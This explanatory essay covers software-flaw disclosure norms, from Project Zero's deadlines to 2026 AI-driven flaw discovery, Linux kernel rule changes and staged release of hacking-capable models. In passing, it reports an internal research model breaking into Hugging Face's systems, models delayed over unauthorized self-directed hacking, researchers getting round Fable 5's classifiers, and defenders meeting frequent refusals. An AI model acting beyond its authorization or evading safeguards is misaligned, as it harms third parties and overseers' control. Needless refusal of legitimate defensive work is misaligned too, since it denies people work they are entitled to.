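In the winter of 2014–15, Project Zero first had to show that it would enforce its disclosure deadline. It had told Microsoft about a Windows flaw on September 30, and it published the details on December 29 although no fix existed. On January 11 it published details of another flaw, even though Microsoft had asked it to wait and planned to release the fix two days later in its monthly update.

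Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) described the decision as "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". It argued that most customers can only wait for a fix after a warning, and that changes to an old operating system take much longer to test than changes to a website. It also stated that attackers almost never exploited privately reported flaws before a fix came out, and attacked far more often when details appeared first. The claim that early publication leads to more attacks is plausible, but the claim that privately reported flaws are almost never exploited is less certain, because attackers who know a secret flaw try not to get caught using it.

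Graham thought Google had picked a rule that suited itself, because it could test and ship a change within a day while Microsoft needed three months. He still supported the rule, and considered 90 days too long, because he thought customers needed vendors who could fix problems quickly. One of his readers replied that nobody can test an operating system in 24 hours.

In February, Google added the grace period and moved deadlines that fell on weekends or public holidays to the next working day. These changes would have given Microsoft the two extra days it wanted in January. Google offered the same terms to every vendor, so it could respond to a reasonable complaint without suggesting that a powerful company could get an extension by protesting.

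### Buyers who want flaws left open

Researchers can sell flaws to brokers or governments instead of reporting them to vendors. These buyers may use the flaws for spying and so want them to stay unfixed. In 2019 the broker Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner.

Vendors long expected to get the same information for free. In 2009 three well-known researchers, Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov, started a campaign called "No More Free Bugs". More vendors began to offer **bug bounties**, rewards for reporting flaws to them. Google raised its top bounty for flaws in its Chrome browser to $3,133.70 in July 2010, apparently in response to Mozilla, according to Slashdot's *Google Up Ante For Disclosure Rules, Increases Bug Bounty* (2010).

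Vendors often make secrecy a condition of paying a bounty. Rain Forest Puppy pointed out in 2000 that researchers who worked for a vendor might have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which he did not mind as long as the vendor then fixed the flaws. But a bounty with a secrecy clause and no deadline gives the vendor back the control it had in the 1990s.

The norm survived the market, partly because many researchers want public credit, which a secret buyer can't give them. The market also gave supporters of deadlines a better argument. Project Zero justifies its policy by pointing to growing evidence that attackers find or buy many of the same flaws that defenders report. If they do, keeping a flaw secret for a long time protects users less than vendors think.

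### Spectre and Meltdown

In mid-2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero discovered the flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown, which other researchers also found independently. Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. A malicious program could exploit this to read other programs' data. Because the flaws were in the chips, chip makers and operating-system developers had to prepare defences together, and Project Zero kept the flaws secret for 216 days instead of its usual 90.

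The companies planned to publish on January 9, 2018, but growing public speculation led them to publish six days early. The embargo had lasted seven months, even though several groups had found the flaws and many companies knew about them.

Rain Forest Puppy had described the basic problem with such embargoes in 2000. If three vendors share a flaw and two have a fix, those two must either leave their customers exposed while they wait for the third or reveal the flaw before the third has a fix. Project Zero avoids passing its reports to third parties for similar reasons. It has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

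### Five exceptions in 12 years

Project Zero has granted only five exceptions, including one for Spectre and Meltdown, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. It lists all five publicly.

| Flaws | Usual deadline | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apple operating systems, 2016 | 90 | 145 |
| Spectre and Meltdown, 2017–18 | 90 | 216 |
| Windows flaw already under attack, 2020 | 7 | 23 |
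| Three flaws already under attack, 2020 | 7 | 98 to 101 |
| Four flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems, 2023 | 90 | 136 to 174 |

These exceptions cover ten of 2,103 cases, or about 0.5 percent, so a vendor with an ordinary flaw should put *θ* very close to 1. The exceptions barely weaken that belief because Project Zero reserves them for cases where publication would probably cause harm on a huge scale that a delay could help prevent, and a vendor can't create such a case by working slowly. Project Zero tightened its deadlines in November 2026, but Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* that it would still grant rare exceptions.

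Vendors also believe the threat because Project Zero has carried it out. By July 2025 it had published 95 unfixed flaws. The arrangement survived these penalties, although price cartels that actually punished their members were more likely to break up. The difference is that Project Zero's penalty affects one vendor over one flaw, and the vendor's next flaw gets a fresh 90 days. A cartel's price war hurts every firm in the market and can be difficult to stop.

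### The case for publishing at once

Supporters of full disclosure still have objections that deadlines don't resolve. During the 90 days, the vendor knows about the danger but its customers don't, so they can't switch off the affected feature, demand a fix or move to another product. If an attacker has found the same flaw, keeping it secret helps the attacker too.

Microsoft's reply that most people would do nothing with the information is fair for home users, but weaker for a bank or hospital whose security staff could act on a warning. Full disclosure would help these organizations but expose everyone else to attack, so the better policy depends partly on how often attackers already know about the flaw. Nobody can measure this well, because successful attackers avoid being detected.

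Project Zero made a small concession to this view in July 2025, when it announced a trial in which it would name the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw but withhold the technical details (Willis, 2025). In 2000, Rain Forest Puppy had called such partial warnings futile because other researchers would go looking for the flaw and might not follow his rules. Project Zero considers the risk small because every complex program has flaws, so an attacker learns little from hearing that someone has found another.

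Project Zero also argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly helps attackers, who usually need several flaws and a lot of extra work to build an attack. Advocates of full disclosure could reasonably ask why it then waits 90 days. One possible answer is that the claim holds only while few unfixed flaws are public. If researchers published every flaw on the day they found it, attackers could choose the easiest to exploit from thousands.

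## Why secrecy about software flaws fails when AI finds them too

An embargo on a software flaw protects users only until an attacker finds the same flaw. When Google chose a 90-day disclosure deadline in 2014, attackers were fairly unlikely to do so within that time. By 2026 AI tools had made it much more likely, and some maintainers gave up on embargoes even though hardly anyone had deliberately broken one.

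### The odds of keeping a secret

Suppose that other people find a given flaw at a steady average rate, and that the average wait until the first of them does so is *m* days. The chance that the secret lasts *t* days is then

**e^(−t/m).**

This is the earlier formula for weaknesses in cryptography, with all other searchers counted together. If *m* is 30, a 90-day embargo holds about 5 percent of the time and a 30-day embargo about 37 percent.

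Rediscovery used to look far slower. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined a private stock of about 200 flaws and estimated that outsiders found 5.7 percent of them per year. *Taking Stock*, published the same year by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, counted duplicate discoveries among more than 4,300 flaws and estimated a rate of 15 to 20 percent per year. The table converts these rates into the chance that an embargo holds.

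| Rate of rediscovery | Average wait | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2017: 5.7% a year | 17 years | 99.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017: 15–20% a year | 4.5 to 6 years | 98–99% | 96–97% | 95–96% |
| Assumed for 2026 | 30 days | 37% | 14% | 5% |

The 2017 rediscovery rates are probably too low, since neither team could count attackers who found a flaw and kept it secret. But even at five times the highest rate, about three in four flaws would have gone through a 90-day embargo without anyone else finding them.

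The 30 days in the last row is only an illustration. Maintainers notice when two people report the same flaw, but they can't see how many flaws only one person has found, so they may overestimate how often people find the same one.

Many rediscoveries are also harmless, because a second honest researcher sends a duplicate report and the embargo can continue. If one finder in ten were hostile, the average wait for a hostile one would be 300 days, and a 90-day embargo would keep the flaw from attackers 74 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement in 2026 was about whether maintainers could count on odds like these.

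### The price of a flaw

In November 2026 OpenAI published the results of an automated search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that one run, which cost $1.2 million, confirmed 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine and produced patches for them. That is roughly $1,280 per flaw. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws in OpenAI*, adds that the model was unreleased and that its agents built a working exploit for every flaw.

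Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public. This suggests that different searchers find many of the same flaws, but nobody can use it to estimate *m* without dates.

InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found five kernel flaws, one of them 23 years old, by having Claude Code go through the source files one by one. Kernel maintainers told Carlini that AI reports were no longer mostly noise, and that their security lists were getting five to ten valid reports a day.

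Google's Project Zero saw the same change. Silvanovich wrote in November that the team was finding several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year. If "several" and "a few" both mean three, that is about a fiftyfold increase.

AI also shortened the time between a fix and an attack. A patch shows which lines of code were wrong, so a skilled attacker could always work backwards from it to the flaw, but this took effort. Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, if imperfect, to assume that attackers need no time. A vendor that ships a fix but withholds the details may give its users only a false sense of secrecy.

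### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

The security firm Theori used its own AI tool to find Copy Fail, the first big kernel flaw of that spring, after about an hour of scanning. The flaw dated from 2017 and let anyone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. Theori reported it privately on March 23, 2026, and developers added a fix to the kernel's main source code on April 1.

Most people get Linux from a distribution, such as Ubuntu or Red Hat Enterprise Linux, and each distribution has to prepare and ship the fix itself. Theori published the flaw and a working exploit on April 29. Major distributions started shipping the fix only in the days after that, although it had been public for four weeks.

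The Linux kernel's security team gets flaws fixed but doesn't coordinate with distributions. That coordination usually happens on a separate private mailing list, linux-distros. Openwall's (2026) log of reports to this list has no entry for Copy Fail in March or April, so it seems nobody used the list to warn distributions.

The researcher Hyunwoo Kim found a related flaw, Dirty Frag, and privately told the kernel's maintainers about it at the end of April. He also sent patches to the public list where developers review networking code, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*. Linux developers commonly fix flaws in the open like this, without mentioning that they are dangerous, and hope that nobody notices the fix among all the other changes.

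On May 7 Kim gave linux-distros the full details and asked for a five-day embargo, until May 12. It lasted about four hours. Someone else published an exploit for part of Dirty Frag, so Kim published everything the same day, with the agreement of the distributions' maintainers. AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had patches or workarounds out by May 8, but The Record's *Dirty Frag* lists SUSE, Debian, Fedora and Amazon Linux as still working on theirs.

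iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that a developer who goes by Trevor spotted a Linux flaw in a public code change and did not know it was under embargo. "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into," Trevor said. Trevor did not use AI to find the flaw.

Trevor released the information without knowing that others were holding it back, so no threat of disapproval could have prevented the release. Kim and the maintainers had kept the secret. Even without Trevor, someone else would have known about one of the two flaws, because another researcher reported it only nine hours after Kim did.

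A week later the same thing nearly happened again. According to Openwall's log, another kernel flaw reached linux-distros on May 14 with publication planned for May 20, but it was public in under three and a half hours.

### The argument among maintainers

Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack. The day before Theori published Copy Fail, he asked other maintainers on oss-security, a public mailing list for open-source security, whether embargoes still made sense. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) wrote that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a large language model (LLM) as easy for others to find, and to "give up trying to pretend there's any point" in an embargo.

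Stanley worried that others might independently find a flaw that was being kept secret. Stanley also worried that, because AI companies train their models on what users type, a maintainer who asked a chatbot to help fix the flaw might be adding it to the model's training data.

The second worry, that a model might learn about a secret flaw from users' text and reveal it during the embargo, turned out to be weaker. Greg Dahlman, a developer, noted that open-source embargoes last at most 14 days, much less than it takes to train a new model. Stanley's projects allow up to 90 days, but he said colleagues estimated that new data takes about six months to reach public models. Some business contracts also forbid training on customers' text, though Stanley wasn't sure he trusted AI companies to keep to those terms.

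Several people had seen flaws rediscovered. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, said that different groups reported the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Clemens Lang of Red Hat had seen duplicate reports arrive during embargoes. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer who had predicted the end of embargoes months earlier, argued in the same thread that they "now play against security" because users stay exposed while maintainers wait (Tarreau, 2026). He didn't think that keeping the strongest models from attackers would help much, since a determined person can run a small model several times and get the same results more slowly.

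I find Bachmeyer's (2026) argument the most persuasive. Even when secrecy works, fewer people can help with the fix, and those who can must be careful about whom they talk to, which can delay the patch. If others have probably found the flaw too, maintainers accept these drawbacks for nothing, and they never find out who else has run the same AI tool and said nothing.

ROI AI, a company that had reported about a dozen flaws to OpenStack, objected most forcefully. ROI AI (2026) said that it had seen little evidence of duplicate reports, that nobody had called any of its own reports a duplicate, and that duplicates would in any case show maintainers what to fix first. It added that publishing reports puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers. Bachmeyer replied that many projects no longer answer bad AI-generated reports, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence that a report was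 not a duplicate. Bachmeyer also suspected that the company's messages were AI-generated advertising.

When OpenStack made one of ROI AI's reports public, ROI AI wrote that it would not have reported the flaw had it known this would happen. ROI AI had something to sell, but its complaint matters because private reporting depends on finders who choose to report, and a project that publishes against their wishes may hear from fewer of them.

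Dahlman thought the dispute missed the main problem, which was that AI had made flaws much easier to find and report without making repairs easier to the same degree. Shortening or ending embargoes would not change that. Stanley's position changed little. He told colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary, and to be careful with public AI services when they had one.

### The kernel's answer: fix it in public

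Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed changes to the kernel's rules on April 26, three days before Copy Fail became public, so neither that flaw nor Dirty Frag was the original cause. By mid-May, the Linux 7.1 documentation included a rule on AI, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*.

The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* guide says that anyone who finds a flaw with AI help "must treat it as public", because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, often on the same day. Reporters still may not publish a reproducer, the code that triggers the flaw. They mention that they have one, and maintainers can ask for it privately.

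In November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, merged a clearer version of the kernel's rules for reporting security bugs. The fix and a description go through the normal public process, while the full report and the reproducer go privately to the maintainers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). According to the new text, keeping such a flaw private "would protect nobody", and reporters who follow the procedure "will never be blamed for it".

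That promise matters because, for decades, a researcher who posted a kernel flaw to a public list could expect criticism. A researcher who thought embargoes had become pointless might still have kept one to avoid trouble. The kernel team told everyone at once that it no longer expected embargoes for one class of flaws, so no researcher had to be the first to abandon them.

However, the rule depends on how the reporter found the flaw, which only the reporter knows. More importantly, an AI discovery proves that at least one model can find the flaw, but a flaw that a person found by hand may be just as easy for a model to find.

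Still, sorting flaws makes sense if some are much easier to find than others. If others find half of all flaws after 3 days on average and the other half after 300, a 90-day embargo on everything keeps a flaw secret until it ends about 37 percent of the time. Cutting the embargo to 7 days raises that only to 54 percent, because others find most of the easy flaws within the week. Giving up secrecy for the easy flaws and keeping it for the hard ones would be better. "Found with AI" is a crude way to tell them apart, but maintainers can apply it on the day a report arrives.

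For other urgent flaws, the kernel team still allows a short embargo. The team can delay releasing a finished fix by up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but only so that others can test it and prepare to roll it out.

### Project Zero's answer: a fixed date

Project Zero changed its policy on November 13. Under the new policy, called "Full X", it publishes the details of a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. X is 90 now, and will fall to 60 on February 2, 2027 and to 30 on January 3, 2028.

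Users no longer have the 30 days that the 2021 policy gave them to install a fix, and the two-week grace period is also gone. The table shows how many days users have between the fix and publication.

| Vendor's fix | 2021 policy | Full 90 | Full 60 | Full 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 30 days | 70 days | 40 days | 10 days |
| Day 47 | 30 days | 43 days | 13 days | Published 17 days before the fix |
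| Day 90 | 30 days | None | Published 30 days before the fix | Published 60 days before the fix |

For now, every day a vendor spends on a fix leaves its users one less day to install it. This gives the vendor a reason to hurry that it didn't have under the old policy.

Silvanovich gives rediscovery as one reason for the change, since a flaw reported in 2026 puts users at much higher immediate risk than one reported a year earlier. Another is the number of reports. Project Zero often had to go back and forth with a vendor about whether a flaw was fixed or whether the grace period applied, which it could no longer do for several flaws a week. A fixed date avoids these negotiations, and software can enforce it.

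The severity of a flaw doesn't affect the date either. Silvanovich argues that severity determines how much harm an attack would do, but not how likely attackers are to find the flaw. That seems slightly too strong, since attackers presumably look harder for flaws that are worth more. But Project Zero reports only serious flaws, so the difference may be small in practice.

The team still publishes after 7 days if attackers are already using a flaw, and earlier than planned if the vendor asks or someone else has made the details public.

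The vendors that receive the most reports from Project Zero worried about a sudden change. They warned that early publication would help attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also warned that engineers might fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more dangerous ones, and that vendors unable to meet a deadline might stop trying.

The last worry fits the earlier model, in which a vendor hurries only if *θL* > *C*. Here *L* is the cost of publication without a fix, and *C* is the extra cost of fixing the flaw on time. A shorter deadline raises *C*, and once *C* is larger than *L*, even certain publication won't make the vendor hurry. Project Zero is lowering *X* in steps to give vendors time to bring *C* down.

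Whether the steps are fast enough depends on how quickly AI improves. If it takes an average of 30 days for someone else to find a flaw, shortening the embargo from 90 days to 30 raises the chance that the flaw stays secret throughout from 5 percent to 37 percent. If that average has halved by January 2028, a 30-day embargo will hold only 14 percent of the time.

### Collapse or adaptation?

The kernel team and Project Zero started from the same observation and ended up with quite different rules.

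| | Linux kernel | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws covered | Those found with AI help | All that the team reports |
| Work on the fix | Public from the start | Private, by the vendor |
| Exploit details | Private, with no date for release | Public after a fixed time |

Much of the difference comes from who can help fix a flaw. Anyone can read the kernel's code and suggest a better patch, so publicity brings the maintainers more help. Publicizing a Windows flaw on the first day would put pressure on Microsoft without bringing it any help, because only Microsoft can repair Windows.

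One can call this a collapse, because the largest open-source project has dropped embargoes for a large share of its flaws. It happened because secrecy became less valuable. Companies released image generators and chatbots because a competitor had, but a maintainer gains no market share by fixing a flaw in public. In the repeated game, rediscovery lowers R, the payoff when everybody keeps quiet. If R falls below P, the payoff when everybody publishes, silence isn't worthwhile however patient the players are, and even a perfectly loyal group would do best to publish.

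Embargoes have also survived where they are short. Openwall's log lists 139 embargoed reports to linux-distros from January to October 2026, including 3 in January and 22 in October. The median time between the private report and publication was 6.7 days. If rediscovery took 30 days on average, a 6.7-day embargo would end before anyone else found the flaw 80 percent of the time. The median excludes the time maintainers spent on a flaw before telling the list, so the full period of secrecy was often longer.

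I would call this change mostly adaptation. People who had followed the old rule argued about it openly, and two influential groups replaced it with written rules that still require restraint. Kernel reporters keep their exploits private, and Project Zero stays silent until its disclosure date. Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, told the oss-security list that maintainers of widely used domain-name servers seemed to agree with Stanley, so the change extends beyond the kernel.

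The kernel's version could still fail because it relies on attackers being unable to work out an exploit from a public fix, and Silvanovich thinks they now can. The kernel team could answer that most of these attackers would have found the flaw anyway. That may be true of determined attackers, but lazy ones can also learn where to look from a public fix.

### Maintainers and late patchers

Both rules call for faster software repairs, but many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Stanley wrote that his team's processes were "bursting at the seams", and that trying to handle so many reports in private led to accidental leaks. Overworked developers depended so heavily on AI tools that some resisted being told not to use them on secret flaws. In March the bug-bounty company HackerOne paused its bounty program because AI-assisted researchers were finding flaws faster than open-source maintainers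 could fix them.

Bad reports also take time. The longest embargo in Openwall's log lasted nearly 58 days and covered a report that later appeared on the public list under the heading "AI slop". Its sender had asked for 90 days.

The kernel team has moved some of this work to the people who send the reports. Reporters must name the exact version affected and supply a reproducer, and those who used AI should also test a proposed fix. Maintainers may ignore anyone who doesn't. This is fair to a company like OpenAI, which can generate patches for the flaws it finds, but maintainers still have to check them. Even at half an hour each, checking OpenAI's 948 patches would take one maintainer about 12 weeks of full-time work.

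Patching in haste can introduce new flaws. *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (Schaumann, 2026) quotes a message in which Kim says that one of the patches for Dirty Frag accidentally opened another way to attack the kernel, which stayed open for about nine days. Public review might catch such mistakes sooner because more people see the patch, although Kim had sent his patches to a public list.

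People who install updates late lose the most. An embargo never protected them for long after a fix came out, but attackers used to need time to turn the fix into an attack, which gave these users time to install it. Techzine reported that attackers had exploited both Copy Fail and Dirty Frag. Until a patch for Dirty Frag arrived, administrators could protect a machine by switching off parts of the kernel, but this also disabled some encrypted network connections and a shared file system.

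Days before Dirty Frag, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates across all their software. Silvanovich also wants vendors to have ways to protect users before a patch exists, such as temporarily disabling the vulnerable code. A large company with its own security staff can do much of this. A small company that updates its servers twice a year was relying on attackers being slow, and neither the kernel's new rules nor Project Zero's can restore that delay.

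## Giving hacking-capable AI models to defenders first

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their models' strongest hacking abilities from the public and gave vetted defenders, such as software makers and utilities, access first. People who install updates late would gain some time if attackers had to wait for models that find flaws. Withholding a model can delay attackers' discovery of thousands of flaws, whereas an embargo keeps one flaw secret at a time. The delay lasts only until attackers get a similar model elsewhere.

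### From Mythos Preview to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI was the first to do this, on a small scale. In February it strengthened safeguards for all users and began a pilot giving vetted defenders access, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

On April 7 Anthropic withheld a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public, with no plan for a general release. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some of the flaws the model had found. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

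Anthropic offered the partners up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that, to the company's knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards good enough for general release.

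A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Smaller AI systems called classifiers screen each request for signs of hacking. When they block a request, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the less restricted version.

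OpenAI built a similar system, Daybreak, with two levels of access. According to The Hacker News (2026), Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with guardrails adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specialized models for finding and exploiting flaws.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use its hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations |
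| May 7 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview | About 200 organizations |
| August 10 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Vetted defenders |
| August 21 | Mythos 5 | Business customers, through a scanning product |
| September 1 | Astra (announced) | A small group of testers |
| October 6 | Mythos 5.1 | Security professionals, at three levels of vetting |
| November 5 | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers, with the rest to follow |

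The August 21 change let more people benefit from Mythos 5 without using it directly. Customers can have the model scan their own code and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they cannot ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access.

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking on its own risk scale. An OpenAI executive told reporters that it could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the public version's safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

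GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra for security work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 48.5 percent of the time on a test of exploiting given flaws, compared with 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the limits researchers set for a task.

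### Holding back models that overstep

In the second half of the year, both companies also delayed models partly because of what the models might do on their own. In August, OpenAI said it was slowing Astra's release to add safety measures. According to Fried, these were meant to prevent malicious use and unauthorized actions by Astra.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay for the company's newest model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company delayed it because criminals might misuse it and because it might take unauthorized actions, such as hacking on its own. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model, and Amodei said the delay could continue if he was not satisfied with the safeguards by January.

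A head start for defenders addresses only the first of these dangers. Vetting a hospital does not protect it from a model that ignores its instructions, so the developer has to fix the model before even trusted customers can use it.

### Rivals, customers, governments and accidents

The companies' behavior in spring does not look like a shared norm. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that in recent tests GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a version with fewer guardrails reserved for vetted defenders. OpenAI vetted defenders as Anthropic did, but did not keep the underlying model from the public.

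Customers mostly pushed for more access. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders often met refusals from the leading models. This pressure helps explain why access widened, but not why the companies restricted it.

The US government applied more direct pressure on June 12, when it barred foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several flaws. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

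Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But it argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a single narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product, and that applying that standard would stop nearly all new releases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to cooperate on safety protocols and report malicious activity, but kept the option of restoring them.

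Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". That month President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary arrangement under which developers offer their strongest models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them.

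In an accident in July, an internal OpenAI research model running with reduced safeguards during hacking tests broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI paused some of its training, including work on Astra, and strengthened its safeguards. It believed the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI became much more cautious about releasing hacking ability between GPT-5.5 in April and Astra in September. In those months it received a government request, caused a serious accident and built a more dangerous model. Any of these could explain the change without a norm, and the timing isn't enough to tell them apart.

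Amodei's announcement in November comes closer to describing a norm. According to Johnson, he suggested that Anthropic would not stand alone while competitors passed it, and that the delay was meant to encourage other companies to call for a wider halt. A norm needs companies that are willing to hold back if others do, but Amodei also wrote of using "market-like forces" to induce good practice elsewhere, which suggests that he did not yet expect others to comply. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had dropped its scaling policy's promise to pause development, as Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported.

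### How quickly open models catch up

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has released its strongest hacking model to the public without safeguards. But defenders' head start also depends on companies that publish model weights, because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggest it could take less time. In the institute's July results, which Commey (2026) discusses in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models of similar hacking ability. The gap had been six to ten months in tests between January and September 2025.

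Counting from April 7, a lag of four to seven months would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. Commey's release records, which run to the end of September, include no test showing that one had arrived. Mythos Preview may be harder to match than earlier models. It was the first model the institute saw complete a simulated network intrusion from start to finish, and the lag estimate for such long tasks is based on only a few simulated networks.

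Open models can also be far cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a long attempt to break into a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The Chinese company Moonshot gave defenders almost no time with its largest model, Kimi K3. It opened hosted access on July 16, the day it announced the model, and published the weights 11 days later. Many small attackers and defenders could not use the weights because Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run K3.

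### Who has to wait?

Commey models the delay separately for each group, assuming that a lab already has an AI model useful for both attack and defense. If the lab withholds it, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute by stealing a model, buying access through an intermediary, building their own or waiting for another company's release. Each group's chance of success is constant over time. Casual attackers can hardly find a substitute. The table uses Commey's baseline figures, which are illustrative.

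| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of still lacking one after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Casual attackers | Very long | Nearly 100% |

Restricting a model delays ordinary defenders more than sophisticated attackers whenever the attackers find substitutes for it faster. This alone does not justify publishing the model, because publication would also help casual attackers, whom restriction delays most, and nobody can recall published weights.

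A head start for selected defenders protects people only if those defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let *D* be the average time the selected defenders need, *A* the average time attackers need, and *W* the length of the head start. The chance that the head start works is

**A / (A + D) × (1 − e^(−W(1/A + 1/D))).**

In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average, attackers need three months, and the head start lasts one year. The head start works only 11 percent of the time, and the chance would still be about 11 percent if the lab never released the model. With the baseline figures, selected defenders need about five months and attackers need just over a year, and the same head start works about 70 percent of the time.

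Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards did the most good in 44 percent of them, a head start for defenders followed by publication in 31 percent, permanent restriction in 18 percent, and publication with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges of assumptions tested, so they are not probabilities. Permanent restriction was best in 8 percent of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32 percent with wider ones.

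Nobody has measured the waiting times, and the lag between closed and open AI models is at best a rough guide to them. The model also treats the groups' searches as independent, although one leak could supply both attackers and defenders on the same day.

### How long should the head start last?

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the race between attackers and defenders in more detail. A lab chooses how many weeks to let defenders use a new model before attackers can. Attackers have to find a flaw and build an exploit, while defenders have to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. The paper sets this last stage at nine weeks, based on an industry average of 63 days to repair a flaw.

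Each other step has a weekly chance of success that depends on the AI model. If that chance is *κ*, the step takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. For an attacker with Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6, the estimated chances are 0.22 for finding the flaw and 0.14 for building the exploit, so the attack is ready after 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 11.7 weeks. The same calculation gives these averages for a single flaw:

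| Who has Mythos Preview | Exploit ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Attackers and defenders | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
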